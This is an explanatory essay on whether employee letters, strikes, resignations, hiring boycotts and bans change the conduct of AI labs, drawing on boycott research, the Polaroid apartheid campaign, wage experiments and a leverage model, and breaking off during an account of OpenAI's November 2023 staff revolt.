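# Do Employee Boycotts, Hiring Bans and Similar Pressure Change the Conduct of AI Companies?

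## The companies, the campaigners and the means of pressure

A pressure campaign is an organised attempt to make a named company change its conduct by harming its interests or threatening to. AI companies have faced such campaigns regularly since about 2018. The early ones were mostly about military and surveillance work, while later ones have also been about the risk that very capable AI systems will cause a catastrophe. Many of these have been staff campaigns, in which a company's own employees write letters, refuse work, protest or resign.

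The recent disputes centre on a few labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory.

Some of the labs' most persistent critics belong to the AI safety community, a loose group of researchers, organisations, funders and forum writers whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. This group is smaller than the "AI community" described in *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), which includes researchers, engineers, students, campaigners and some other technology workers, whatever their concerns.

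Members of the AI safety community criticise the labs and also work for them. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described leaving a large funder of AI safety research after almost seven years to help design Claude's character. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026, lists their earlier jobs at Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies misaligned behaviour in AI systems. Funders in the community once gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars, partly in the hope that seats on its board would bring influence. The community also overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. More recently, the *Opportunities Board*, a jobs page of that movement, advertised a post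 at the OpenAI Foundation awarding grants for safety research.

People who take these jobs usually argue that a worried person can do more good inside a lab, where it makes its decisions. Their critics reply that they make a reckless business look respectable, and that they confuse the public by warning of extinction while taking a salary from the companies they warn about. A call to shun a lab therefore affects friends, former colleagues and grantees. The people most likely to heed it are also those who care most about safety, and the lab can replace them with people who care less. Some critics accept that outcome because they would rather the labs hire weaker recruits than keep the community's endorsement.

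Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* treats the same overlap as the source of the campaigners' strength. Wiblin hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people worried about AI, and he asks for more pressure on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He argues that many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, and that managers fear that staff will decide they work for "the bad guys" and that hiring will suffer. He says such pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for modest effort, but he is also recruiting people to apply more of it.

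### The means of pressure

Some of the following means are open only to employees, others to anyone.

- An open letter puts a demand in public over many names. In April 2018, Belfield records, 3,000 Google employees signed one against Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense.
- Refusal of a task means keeping the job and declining one piece of work. DeepMind staff seeking union recognition in 2026 wanted a right to do this on moral grounds, according to Middle East Eye.
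- In a strike, employees stop work together. Some 20,000 Google employees and contractors did so for a day in November 2018, in protest at sexual harassment and misconduct.
- A public resignation is a departure with the reason attached. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that key colleagues who stayed publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe.
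- In a hiring boycott, people decline to work for a named company or urge others to decline. Writers on the AI safety community's forums have called on it to stop endorsing jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic.
- Delisting is a job board's removal of a company's vacancies. Critics asked 80,000 Hours to delist OpenAI in 2024, and it kept only posts in information security and direct safety work.
- A hiring ban is an employer's rule against hiring people who have worked for a named company. A safety research group would impose one by turning away every applicant with OpenAI on their CV.
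- Social stigma makes a job at a lab embarrassing among friends and peers. After OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive, Sam Altman, against the board in November 2023, one member of the AI safety community planned a gentle but searching talk with each signatory he knew.
- In a customer boycott, buyers stop paying, as when users cancel a chatbot subscription until its maker drops a contract.

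A hiring ban, in the strict sense, is another employer's refusal to hire people who have worked at a lab. People also use the phrase loosely for attempts to keep recruits from joining a lab, which are hiring boycotts. A boycott hurts the lab directly if it cannot fill its posts. A ban affects the lab only if potential recruits hear of the rule and stay away for fear of closing off later jobs. Meanwhile, the ban falls on those who leave, including those who leave in protest. A safety organisation with a strict ban on former OpenAI staff would have to turn away Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom OpenAI itself dismissed.

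### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard vocabulary for these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines what people do when a firm or organisation they deal with gets worse. They may leave, as a customer does by buying elsewhere and an employee by quitting, which Hirschman called exit. Or they may stay and complain, petition or protest to change what they object to, which he called voice. Voice generally takes the individual more time and effort than exit, but it gives management an explanation, which exit does not. Loyalty keeps people in place long enough to try voice.

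Managers pay more attention to a complaint from someone who could leave. But when leaving is easy, the people who would have complained most forcefully tend to leave first.

An open letter is voice alone. Refusing a task and going on strike reinforce voice by withholding labour, while the employee keeps the job. Public resignation combines exit with voice, but each person can use it only once. Threatening to resign demands less of employees, because it uses the pressure of exit without requiring them to leave. The best-known example at an AI lab came in November 2023, when OpenAI's employees threatened to move to Microsoft together unless the directors who had dismissed Altman stepped down. Altman returned, and the episode was a defeat for the AI safety community, which had considered some of those directors its members.

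Hirschman placed the boycott on the border between exit and voice, because boycotters leave but promise to return if the firm changes its conduct. That fits a customer boycott, and it fits a hiring boycott if the organisers say what would end it. Without such a condition, a hiring boycott is only exit, by people who had never joined, and the lab has nothing to gain by conceding. People who delist a company or stigmatise its staff push others to leave or not to join, without leaving anything themselves. A hiring ban may discourage people from joining, but it also makes leaving harder for current staff, who have fewer places to go.

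*Exit vs. Voice*, an economics working paper, compares exit (boycotts and divestment) with voice (engagement by investors). In its model of a competitive market, exit does less than voice to push firms towards socially responsible behaviour, and an individual's incentive to join a boycott need not match what would be best for society. The result applies to customers and investors, whose money is easy to replace. Top AI researchers may be harder to replace. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, once advised researchers who disliked a company's conduct to "vote with their feet", arguing that they were in short supply, and Belfield considered that scarcity a main source of their bargaining power.

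Another weakness of exit is that the people who leave can start another frontier AI company. Dario Amodei and a few colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and went on to found Anthropic.

The argument continues among lab employees. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a blog post from the autumn of 2026, opens with the question of whether safety-minded staff should quit in protest or stay and fight. It favours organising for those who stay, and points those who leave to legal and media advice so that their departure attracts attention.

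### Four kinds of demand

Campaigners have asked AI companies to drop contracts, accept limits on use, adopt safety commitments, and slow or stop development. These demands differ in how much the company would have to give up and in how easily an outsider could tell whether it had complied.

Of the demands made on companies, dropping a contract involves the most definite loss, which is the revenue from that contract and some of the customer's goodwill. This loss may be small for a large company. Compliance is also comparatively easy to see. Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew Project Maven, and it would have had difficulty hiding a renewal from the employees who had objected. Secret contracts and subcontracted work are harder to track.

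Under a limit on use, the company keeps the customer but forbids certain applications. The DeepMind staff asked Google to restore an abandoned commitment not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. The company can go on selling only if the customer accepts the limit. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Anthropic was the only leading lab to have refused the kind of deal that Google, OpenAI and others had signed with the Pentagon. The Pentagon then organised what was in effect a boycott of Anthropic. It ordered the military and all defence contractors to stop using the company's products and labelled it a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic was contesting in court. Compliance with a limit is also difficult to check, because outsiders can read a published clause but cannot see what an army does with a model on a classified network.

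Safety commitments cover promises about testing, outside scrutiny and the treatment of staff who raise concerns. The Verge reported that in June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI labs, most of them from OpenAI and six of them anonymous, published a letter asking AI companies to give up non-disparagement clauses, which forbid departing staff to criticise their old employer, and to set up a way of raising concerns anonymously. Such promises are easy to announce but harder to keep if they later require a company to delay a product or tolerate an embarrassing disclosure. How far outsiders can check them depends on the wording. Departing employees can see whether their exit papers contain a non-disparagement clause, but a promise to test "carefully" is too vague to check. Astral Codex Ten suggests that staff demand independent evaluators with the same access as employees by a fixed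 date, which outsiders could at least partly check. The post adds that an organised workforce could help an honest management, because executives struggle to make credible promises when nobody inside the company can enforce them.

Slowing or stopping development would hurt a lab most, because its whole business depends on the product. In July 2026 employees of several large AI companies, with support from vice-presidents at Meta and Google, urged the US government to take a more cautious approach, according to WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026). Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. It makes sense to take this demand to a government, which could bind every lab at once, because a lab that slows down alone may only hand the lead to a rival. That risk is also the managers'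 best argument against conceding. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*, which relays reporting by Axios, describes some researchers calling for a pause in training while management concentrates on maintaining its competitive position.

Outsiders would struggle to confirm a pause. They can see that a company has delayed a launch, but training happens inside data centres, and a lab could hold back a product while building its successor.

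In a narrower version, employees press a lab to forgo one line of research. Astral Codex Ten gives the hypothetical example of OpenAI ordering its researchers to build a "looped transformer", a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. The researchers could refuse and ask their counterparts at Anthropic to promise to strike if Anthropic tried to build it instead. That would remove the fear of losing ground to Anthropic, though the post acknowledges that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build it.

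### Whose campaigns supply the evidence

The AI safety community mostly asks for safety commitments or a slower pace. Most of the evidence about whether pressure works comes from people outside that community who made different demands.

Peace campaigners became involved early. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013 to seek an international ban on weapons that select and kill targets by themselves. In April 2018 fifty researchers pledged to end all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, over a research centre's links with an arms company, and KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons. Several staff campaigns have concerned Palestinian rights. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) cites an anonymous letter in which Google and Amazon workers pressed their employers to cancel a contract with Israel. DeepMind staff took up both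 causes when they sought recognition for two trade unions and an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military.

Labour campaigns can be mistaken for safety campaigns. Mint's *Microsoft buyouts* describes a letter from "Concerned Microsoft Workers" against a "speed-at-all-costs" approach to AI. The signatories' worries included workload, job security, customer safety and the environment, but severe harm from advanced AI was not their main complaint. They wanted a say in how Microsoft builds and uses AI, and an end to rewards and reprimands tied to using it.

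These campaigns have the longer record, and many concerned a particular contract, so researchers can check what happened to it. But that record mainly covers concessions that are easier to make and more visible. Google could give up Project Maven and remain the same business, but a lab that stopped training new models would become a different one. Workers' willingness to resist has also shifted. In November 2025, Reis saw signs that AI workers had been resisting less in recent years, but by May 2026 more than 600 Google employees had signed a letter against the company's new Pentagon deal.

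Safety-minded staff have begun to borrow methods from the labour movement. A group called the Coalition Of Concerned AI Staff supports lab employees who want to organise. Astral Codex Ten advises these employees to organise first around the automation of AI research, because it threatens jobs at the labs and so might win over colleagues who do not share their fears about AI.

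## How to tell whether a campaign worked

A concession is a change that a company says it will make in response to a campaign's demand. When a company announces one, newspapers report it and the campaigners usually claim victory. Five tests, in rough order of difficulty, show whether anything more came of the announcement.

1. Was there a concession? An observer can compare the company's words with the original demand. Soule (2021), in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?*, separates concrete concessions from symbolic concessions and symbolic gestures. Ending a contract is concrete, while a statement of sympathy with the protesters commits the company to nothing.
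2. Did the company carry it out? The evidence lies in contracts, deliveries and the accounts of people who handled the work. A company can keep its own word while a reseller or subcontractor goes on supplying the same customer.
3. Did it last? Durability is the time a concession stays in force once the pressure ends. Nobody can judge it in the first year.
4. Did the work stop or move elsewhere? Displacement means that another company takes over the contested work. An employee who only wanted no part in the work may not mind, but one who wanted to prevent it has failed.
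5. Would it have happened anyway? The company may already have planned the change, or may have feared a new law more than its staff. Observers can look for plans older than the campaign, or at similar companies that faced no campaign. Executives' own explanations are weak evidence, because admitting that pressure worked invites more of it.

A campaign can win a concession and achieve nothing else. Suppose staff at a lab protest against sales of its model to the police, and the lab announces that it will end them. Some police forces keep using the model through a reseller whose contract the lab never changed, and others switch to a rival's model. Two years later, when the organisers have left, the lab quietly allows police use again. It then emerges that the board had decided to suspend the sales before anyone protested, because they were losing money.

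### What studies of boycotts have found

The large studies mostly measure only whether the company conceded or was harmed, and they cover consumer boycotts and street protests more than staff campaigns. Brayden King, a professor of management at Northwestern University, produced several of them.

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) found that boycotted companies conceded more often when the boycott received heavy press coverage, and that coverage had a stronger effect on companies whose reputation had recently fallen. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) reviewed this and earlier research and estimated that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some sort of concession.

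"Some sort of concession" can mean many things. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement it considered racist. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced that it would raise its spending with minority businesses by 35 per cent. Withdrawing an advertisement costs a car maker very little, so a success rate that includes such cases is a poor guide to whether a company would agree to give up a line of business.

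Companies seem to concede for reasons other than lost sales. The typical boycott "doesn't have much impact on sales revenue", King said in *Do Boycotts Work?*, from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research. Danye Wang later studied how shoppers responded to such campaigns, using store visits and card payments at more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020. She found that the campaigns rarely succeeded and that waiting for them to pass might be a company's best response, according to the University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*. There are exceptions. Soule lists a 4.7 per cent fall in sales after the campaigns against sweatshops in the 1990s, and $50 million in sales that Fruit of the Loom lost during a boycott in 2009.

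Investors react more than shoppers do. For a 2011 study, King collected 133 boycotts of publicly traded companies in the United States between 1990 and 2005, and could analyse 177 of their 189 targets. He predicted each company's share price from its previous 239 days of trading, then compared the prediction with the actual price on the day the boycott was announced and the day after. He excluded cases where other important news, such as an earnings report, fell in the same two days. According to the Kellogg School of Management, where King teaches, shares fell on average by half a per cent at the announcement and by 0.7 per cent for each later day of national coverage.

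Demonstrations, celebrity supporters and a large formal organisation behind the boycott all brought more coverage, but none of them deepened the initial fall in the share price. That fall depended more on the target. It was larger for large companies and smaller for companies with money to spare. A high place in *Fortune* magazine's ranking of admired companies also reduced the initial fall, but it attracted more coverage. An earlier analysis of protests had a similar result. According to BYU, the American university where King then taught, he and his colleagues examined 342 protests reported in *The New York Times* and found that share prices fell by 0.1 per cent for each paragraph the newspaper printed, regardless of the number of protesters.

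A falling share price shows that investors noticed a campaign, but the company may not have changed its conduct. Many companies also respond without conceding anything. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) counted the press releases in which 221 boycott targets advertised their good works, such as charitable gifts or environmental schemes. The average rose from 2.4 in the six months before a boycott to 3.4 in the six months after, and none of the later releases mentioned the boycott. An ethics grant announced shortly after a protest should therefore count as a concession only if somebody had asked for it.

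It is uncertain how far these findings apply to staff campaigns. Employees threaten a company's work more directly than its sales, though a public quarrel with staff presumably damages its reputation in much the same way. There appears to be no comparable success rate for employee activism. In *The Future of Tech Labor*, Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 organisers from 28 American workplaces about their motives, obstacles and strategies, and noted that retaliation against organisers was becoming more common. They recruited participants through activist channels and a conference for organisers, and left out some results that employers might use against unions. Those choices were sensible for a study of how people organise, but they mean the study can't be used to calculate how often organisers succeed.

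### Which campaigns enter the record

The figure of a quarter or more applies to boycotts that reached the newspapers. King's assistants found cases by searching five national papers for the word "boycott", so they missed any boycott call those papers didn't cover. Newspapers also prefer to cover famous targets. King defended the method by arguing that a boycott without any coverage has little chance of disrupting a company. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain disruption, but the method is less helpful to a campaigner who wants to know the odds of success before starting.

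McDonnell and King thought it likely that no company in the unreported cases had responded. If 100 reported boycotts produce 25 concessions, and another 300 go unreported and produce none, counting the unreported boycotts lowers the success rate from 25 per cent to about 6 per cent. Nobody knows how many boycotts actually go unreported.

Quiet concessions can lead observers to underestimate a campaign's effect. Companies have little reason to publicise a retreat, and a manager who drops a bid because a few engineers objected may leave no public trace. This is probably a bigger problem for staff campaigns than for boycotts, which need publicity, because staff can object privately in a meeting. The public record of employee activism may therefore omit many of its easiest successes, as well as most of its failures.

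Coverage and concessions may also have a common cause. A shocking grievance attracts reporters and embarrasses managers, and it might have led the company to concede even with less coverage. King's findings are good evidence that well-covered campaigns do better, but weaker evidence that a campaign with a dull grievance could improve its chances by getting more coverage.

### Belfield's assessment, six years on

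Belfield reviewed the AI community's activism from 2013 to 2019 and concluded that it had won some notable successes. He relied on prominent examples, so the same selection problem applies. The successes he listed at Google were the decision to let Project Maven lapse, the publication of the company's AI principles, its withdrawal from bidding for JEDI (a Pentagon cloud-computing contract), and the end of forced arbitration for full-time staff. The walkout of November 2018 contributed to the last of these. Belfield was less sure about the open letters against work for American immigration agencies. The campaign against autonomous weapons had put the subject on the international agenda but had not secured a ban or stopped military research.

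Belfield attributed the successes largely to workers' bargaining power. AI companies depended on products that needed constant upkeep and, often, on consumers' goodwill, and their staff were scarce and willing to act together. But few workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements kept many from speaking publicly. Belfield expected the supply of trained people to grow but did not know whether demand would grow as fast.

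Most of the successes he listed were concessions, and the Google decisions were less than two years old when he wrote, too recent to judge whether they would last. He also gave little evidence about what would have happened without the activism. In his account of the KAIST boycott, for example, the university "clarified" that it would not work on autonomous weapons, which leaves open whether the boycott changed its plans or it never had such plans.

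Later events have changed the assessment of military work most. Belfield wrote that activism had "temporarily paused, and perhaps lastingly complicated" relations between the American armed forces and technology companies. The pause was temporary. Google has since dropped its pledge on weapons and, like OpenAI, signed a deal with the Pentagon. In an appendix, Belfield had treated employees as a possible "veto player", someone whose agreement any change requires, but the Google employees who objected to the new deal could not block it.

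Belfield's list of new groups that the community had founded to understand and shape AI's effects on society included OpenAI, created in December 2015. He noted that it had since become a company, and by 2026 it was one of the main targets of pressure campaigns. His doubts have held up better than the successes he cited. He questioned whether a larger AI workforce would stay as united as the small one that had attended the same few conferences, and warned that the people who favoured working with armed forces might be more united than their opponents.

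### The Polaroid workers' campaign, 1970 to 1977

A much older campaign, by workers at the American instant-camera maker Polaroid, has a long enough record to go through all five tests. Brief accounts present it as a clear victory. Democracy Now!'s *Polaroid & Apartheid* (2013) credits the workers with helping to launch the movement for divestment from South Africa, and adds that the company had finally withdrawn from the country by 1977.

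Jones relays Caroline Hunter's account of how the campaign began in *Boston Art Review*. Hunter was the first Black research scientist Polaroid hired. In 1970 she and a colleague, Ken Williams, saw an identity card on a bulletin board at the company's headquarters. It carried a coworker's photograph, an African name and the name of a South African department. South Africa's white government required Black people to carry identity documents called passbooks, which it used to control where they lived and worked. Hunter and Williams founded the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement. According to *Actions at Polaroid*, a Science for the People article sympathetic to the campaign, the movement issued three demands on 8 October, the first of which was complete disengagement from South Africa.

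Polaroid conceded part of what the workers wanted within weeks. The Harvard Crimson's *Polaroid Stops Selling Its Film Products To South Africa* (1970) reported on 23 October that the company would halt sales that might serve apartheid, two weeks after more than 200 people, mostly employees, had rallied against them. The movement still called for an international boycott on 27 October. In January 1971 Polaroid announced what became known as the Polaroid Experiment in full-page newspaper advertisements. According to the African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement*, the company banned all sales to the South African government, including the army and police, and promised better pay and more training at its local distributors. It would otherwise stay in the country. This was a concrete but partial concession, because the workers had asked Polaroid to stop all sales until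 apartheid ended.

Polaroid carried out only some of it. *Polaroid in Südafrika* (Jelonnek, 2019), a history of the dispute, found isolated improvements in pay, conditions and training. The ban on government sales had an obvious weakness, because an independent distributor, Frank & Hirsch, sold Polaroid's goods in South Africa. Thomas Wyman, a senior vice-president, admitted to a US House committee in 1971 that film for machines already in the country might still reach the government indirectly. In 1977 Robert Lenzner, a *Boston Globe* reporter, revealed that Frank & Hirsch was selling to the government in breach of the policy. Polaroid's management denied knowing of these sales, according to UW Oshkosh's *Polaroid presence in South Africa*.

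The ban remained official policy for almost seven years, well after the workers' movement had faded. Polaroid then went further and cut all business ties with South Africa on 21 November 1977. GBH's *Say Brother; Polaroid in South Africa*, the catalogue entry for a television programme about the decision, calls Polaroid the first major American firm to leave the country for political reasons. Jelonnek puts the end of deliveries shortly after a newspaper article of 7 December, but the catalogue is probably more reliable because it gives an exact day. Although the concession lasted on paper, the government was obtaining Polaroid products for at least part of the time the ban was in force.

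Whether the work stopped depends on how much the passbook system needed Polaroid, which the campaigners probably overstated. Science for the People's *Polaroid Fires Workers* claimed that Polaroid's ID-2, a machine for making colour identity cards, was producing the passbooks of 15 million people. Ten Polaroid employees replied in the magazine *Physics Today* in April 1971 that nobody had ever used the ID-2 for passbook photographs. They said that 65 of the machines had gone to South Africa, 13 of them to the military, and that the company's inquiries had found Polaroid film in about 10 per cent of passbook photographs. Jelonnek doubted parts of this reply, but he also found no passbook in the ID-2's format. If the 10 per cent figure is roughly right, other manufacturers already supplied most of the film and could have supplied the rest. The campaign ended Polaroid's direct part in the system,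 but there is no sign that it stopped the system from working, and the pass laws remained in force until 1986.

Polaroid would almost certainly not have imposed its 1971 ban without the protests. From 1966 to 1969 its annual reports had presented the ID-2 as the most important industrial use of instant photography. The machine disappeared from the reports in 1970, as the protests peaked, and shareholders soon read about better conditions at Frank & Hirsch instead. Conceding also cost Polaroid little, since by the company's own account South Africa provided only a small share of its sales.

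Edwin Land, the head of Polaroid, had a reason not to withdraw completely from South Africa. Boston University's *The US Responds to Apartheid* (2013) reproduces remarks in which he said that if the company ended all its business there, the newspapers would be full of the workers' movement. Jelonnek quotes him adding that new demands would soon follow. In October 1971 the movement claimed that the boycott had cost Polaroid $15 million in sales (Science for the People, *Press Release from Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement*, 1972), but the fall in sales could have had other causes.

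The withdrawal of 1977 is harder to credit to the workers. A journalist's discovery set it off, years after their campaign had declined. But the discovery embarrassed Polaroid because the company, under pressure from its staff, had publicly promised not to sell to the government. The campaign may also have influenced other companies. *The World Is Watching* (2015) argues that Polaroid's experiment led American firms to question their presence in South Africa and inspired student divestment campaigns. It also traces the Sullivan Principles of 1977, a code for the treatment of workers in South Africa, to Polaroid. Judging the campaign only by Polaroid's own sales would miss these effects, although they are the hardest to prove.

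Both organisers lost their jobs. Williams left first, in what Jelonnek's sources describe as a forced resignation. Hunter spoke in favour of the boycott at the United Nations in 1971, and most accounts place her dismissal in that year, though UW Oshkosh gives 1970. Polaroid also dismissed other members, and the movement became less active. When the company left South Africa more than six years later, Hunter was still campaigning, by then for People Against National Identity Cards.

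## What a lab loses when people refuse to work for it

Polaroid's ban on sales to the South African government cost the company little, which made it easier to concede. Managers at an AI lab can make a similar calculation when staff threaten to leave. They can set the damage that a campaign can credibly do against what the company would give up by conceding, and that comparison determines the campaign's leverage. A company has a financial reason to concede when

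p·n·(R + D) + B > V + P

- n is the number of people who threaten to leave. In a hiring boycott, it is the number of likely recruits who say they will stay away.
- p is the chance that each of them carries out the threat, so p·n is the number of people the company should expect to lose.
- R is the cost of replacing one person, including recruitment, higher pay and training.
- D is the cost of the delay that one departure causes, such as a product that reaches customers late.
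- B is the custom and reputation the company loses if it continues the contested conduct.
- V is the profit from that conduct.
- P is any penalty for giving it up, such as a government customer cancelling its other orders.

The numbers below are invented, and the amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Small contract | Large contract, same campaign | Large contract, mass threat | Large contract, key researchers |
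|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |
| p | 5% | 5% | 25% | 80% |
| Expected departures | 5 | 5 | 250 | 20 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Cost of holding out** | **15** | **15** | **505** | **505** |
| V | 10 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| P | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| **Cost of conceding** | **10** | **500** | **500** | **500** |
| Reason to concede? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

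Five departures and some bad publicity are enough to make the small contract not worth keeping. Without the reputational cost, B, keeping that contract would cost the company exactly as much as dropping it. For the large contract, B hardly matters, and the same campaign threatens to cost the company only 3 per cent of what it would lose by conceding. Conceding would make financial sense only if managers expected at least 248 ordinary departures, or 148 if there were no penalty. Losing twenty people who are very hard to replace can do as much damage as losing 250 ordinary employees.

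An employee risks little by signing a letter, so n can be large while p stays tiny. More than 4,000 Google employees signed the petition against Project Maven and a dozen resigned, or about three for every thousand signatures, according to Nextgov's *Google Had 85,000 Reasons to Change its Mind About Its Pentagon Contract*. Google still decided not to renew the contract. Nextgov attributed the decision to Google's long competition with Facebook, Apple and others for programmers, which meant it could not risk putting off recruits. If so, Google was more worried about potential applicants than about the dozen who left. Google was also reportedly eager for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion over a decade, so P may have been much larger than the profit from Maven. The risk of such a penalty became more obvious in 2026, when the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing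 its terms.

The formula simplifies by treating each departure as separate, but a team of ten that loses eight may stop functioning altogether. It also leaves out precedent. A company that gives way once may face further demands, which worried Edwin Land at Polaroid. Conceding can also annoy employees who like the contested work. *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports a survey of 164 AI professionals in which 38 per cent felt positive about working on Pentagon projects and 40 per cent were neutral. Only 1.4 per cent of the people approached replied, so the result is a rough guide at best, but it suggests campaigners shouldn't assume most of their colleagues agree with them.

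### Pay for work that people think wrong

If enough people refuse a job, the employer has to pay more to fill it. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on how much more, using Swiss wage data and two laboratory experiments.

For the wage data, they asked people to rate how moral or immoral various industries were, and compared the ratings with hourly pay between 2010 and 2016. They adjusted for workers' age, experience and other factors, and found that pay was 14.8 per cent higher for each standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) of perceived immorality. That estimate used 32,638 observations from industries that the researchers had chosen themselves. When assistants who did not know the research question chose the industries, giving 47,935 observations, the premium was 7.4 per cent with students' ratings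 and 9.1 per cent with ratings from a broadly representative sample of 303 people. Industries such as tobacco and weapons may differ from others in ways the researchers could not observe, so perceived immorality may not explain the whole premium.

The experiments avoided that problem by changing only the moral character of the job. In the first, 240 participants in Zurich competed for work in groups of six over 15 rounds. The job was to advise a stranger on a choice that affected the stranger's pay and a donation for malaria treatment. In 12 groups, the advice was honest and made little difference. In the other 28, the worker had to recommend the one harmful option while claiming that it would save the most children. Wages averaged 2.58 francs more for the dishonest job, a large premium when pay for the honest job settled at about 2.90 francs. The gap grew over time, even though the people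 who refused could see others earning the higher wage.

The second experiment had 354 participants. In the harmful version of the job, they spread a false claim about gun violence and moved money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which campaigns against gun regulation. In the beneficial version, they spread a true claim and moved money to the charity. Over the last five rounds, the harmful job paid 1.59 times as much as the beneficial one. The beneficial job paid about the same as a neutral one, so participants demanded extra pay for doing harm but did not accept less for doing good.

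Other researchers have found that people do accept lower pay from an employer they admire. For *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) hired people through two online labour marketplaces and told some of them about the employer's social responsibility. Those workers' wage bids were 44 per cent lower in one marketplace. In the other, the average reduction was marginal, but the best performers gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have asked for. Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) set up their own firm, studied more than 1,100 job seekers and found that advertising the work as socially oriented attracted more productive employees.

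These experiments used short jobs and small sums, so their percentages are not a direct guide to AI researchers' salaries. The findings do suggest that a lab benefits from recruiting on its mission, and could lose that benefit if recruits stopped believing in the mission. The lab might then have to pay more to everyone it employs, as well as losing the people who refuse to work there. If stigma raised pay by 1 per cent at a lab with a payroll of $1 billion (again, invented numbers), the lab would pay an extra $10 million a year. That equals the profit from the small contract, but is a thirtieth of the profit from the large one.

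### Replaceability

A lab can usually fill a post by offering higher pay, so critics can argue that refusing to work there achieves little. Their argument depends on replaceability, the extent to which someone equally able would do the job if a given person refused it. Suppose a lab has ten good applicants for one position. If the best applicant declines, the lab hires the second best. The person who refused loses a salary and changes the outcome only by the difference between the two candidates.

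Whether that is right depends partly on what happens to the unfilled job. In the first experiment by Schneider and colleagues, a job that nobody wanted at the going wage stayed undone, so refusing reduced the harm. Groups offered the honest work did about six jobs a round, while those offered the harmful work averaged fewer than four.

In the second experiment, the researchers fixed the number of jobs at four and had simulated workers take any that people declined. Each worker could also give up 0.20 francs to reduce the harm, which the simulated workers never did. The participants knew all this, so anyone who cared only about the result had a reason to take the job and pay to reduce the harm. Yet the participants who had been more honest in an earlier game bid for the harmful job in 79.4 per cent of rounds, compared with 96.8 per cent for the others. One person gave up substantial earnings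 and left the session, despite knowing that this would not affect the donations. Many people evidently refuse because they do not want to take part, whatever the effect. Campaigners can expect some refusals even when replacements are available, but the refusals do not show that less of the work is being done.

Defenders of refusal can reply that AI research depends on scarce skills and small teams. The second-best candidate for a senior research post may be much weaker than the best, or may already work for a rival. A replacement also needs time to learn what the previous person knew about why past experiments failed, and colleagues lose time teaching it. High pay lends this reply some support. By 2024, experienced AI researchers and engineers had reportedly received packages of up to $10 million (Lazzaro, 2024, *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*). Employers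 would be unlikely to pay so much if someone nearly as good were available for far less.

Even if a company replaces the person who refuses, it still loses R and D, so a refusal can add to a campaign's leverage without stopping the work. The objection that people can be replaced is also weaker against a collective refusal than an individual one, because a lab that can replace one researcher in a month may be unable to replace fifty.

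The replacement may also be less careful. In the first experiment, people who had lied for gain in the earlier game were 26.6 percentage points more likely than the rest to do the harmful job. In the second, such people chose the more socially beneficial option at work 16 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the others. If a lab's safety researchers resign and less scrupulous people replace them, the lab may become more dangerous and less responsive to later protests.

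In the same experiment, however, workers in the harmful job were unexpectedly 17.2 percentage points more likely to choose the costly, more beneficial option than workers in the beneficial job. Their higher pay may have made them more generous, or they may have wanted to make up for what they were doing. People who take a job with a bad reputation will not necessarily do it carelessly.

### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

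OpenAI's staff had unusual leverage when its board dismissed Sam Altman. A nonprofit controlled the company's commercial business, and the nonprofit's directors could remove the chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had prepared a report for the board in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment that was not conducive to developing safe AI. The directors relied partly on this report when they voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman on 17 November, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), which covered Sutskever's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

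Microsoft, which had put $13 billion into OpenAI, soon gave the staff another place to work. In a statement dated 19 November, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new research team there "together with colleagues" (Microsoft, 2023).

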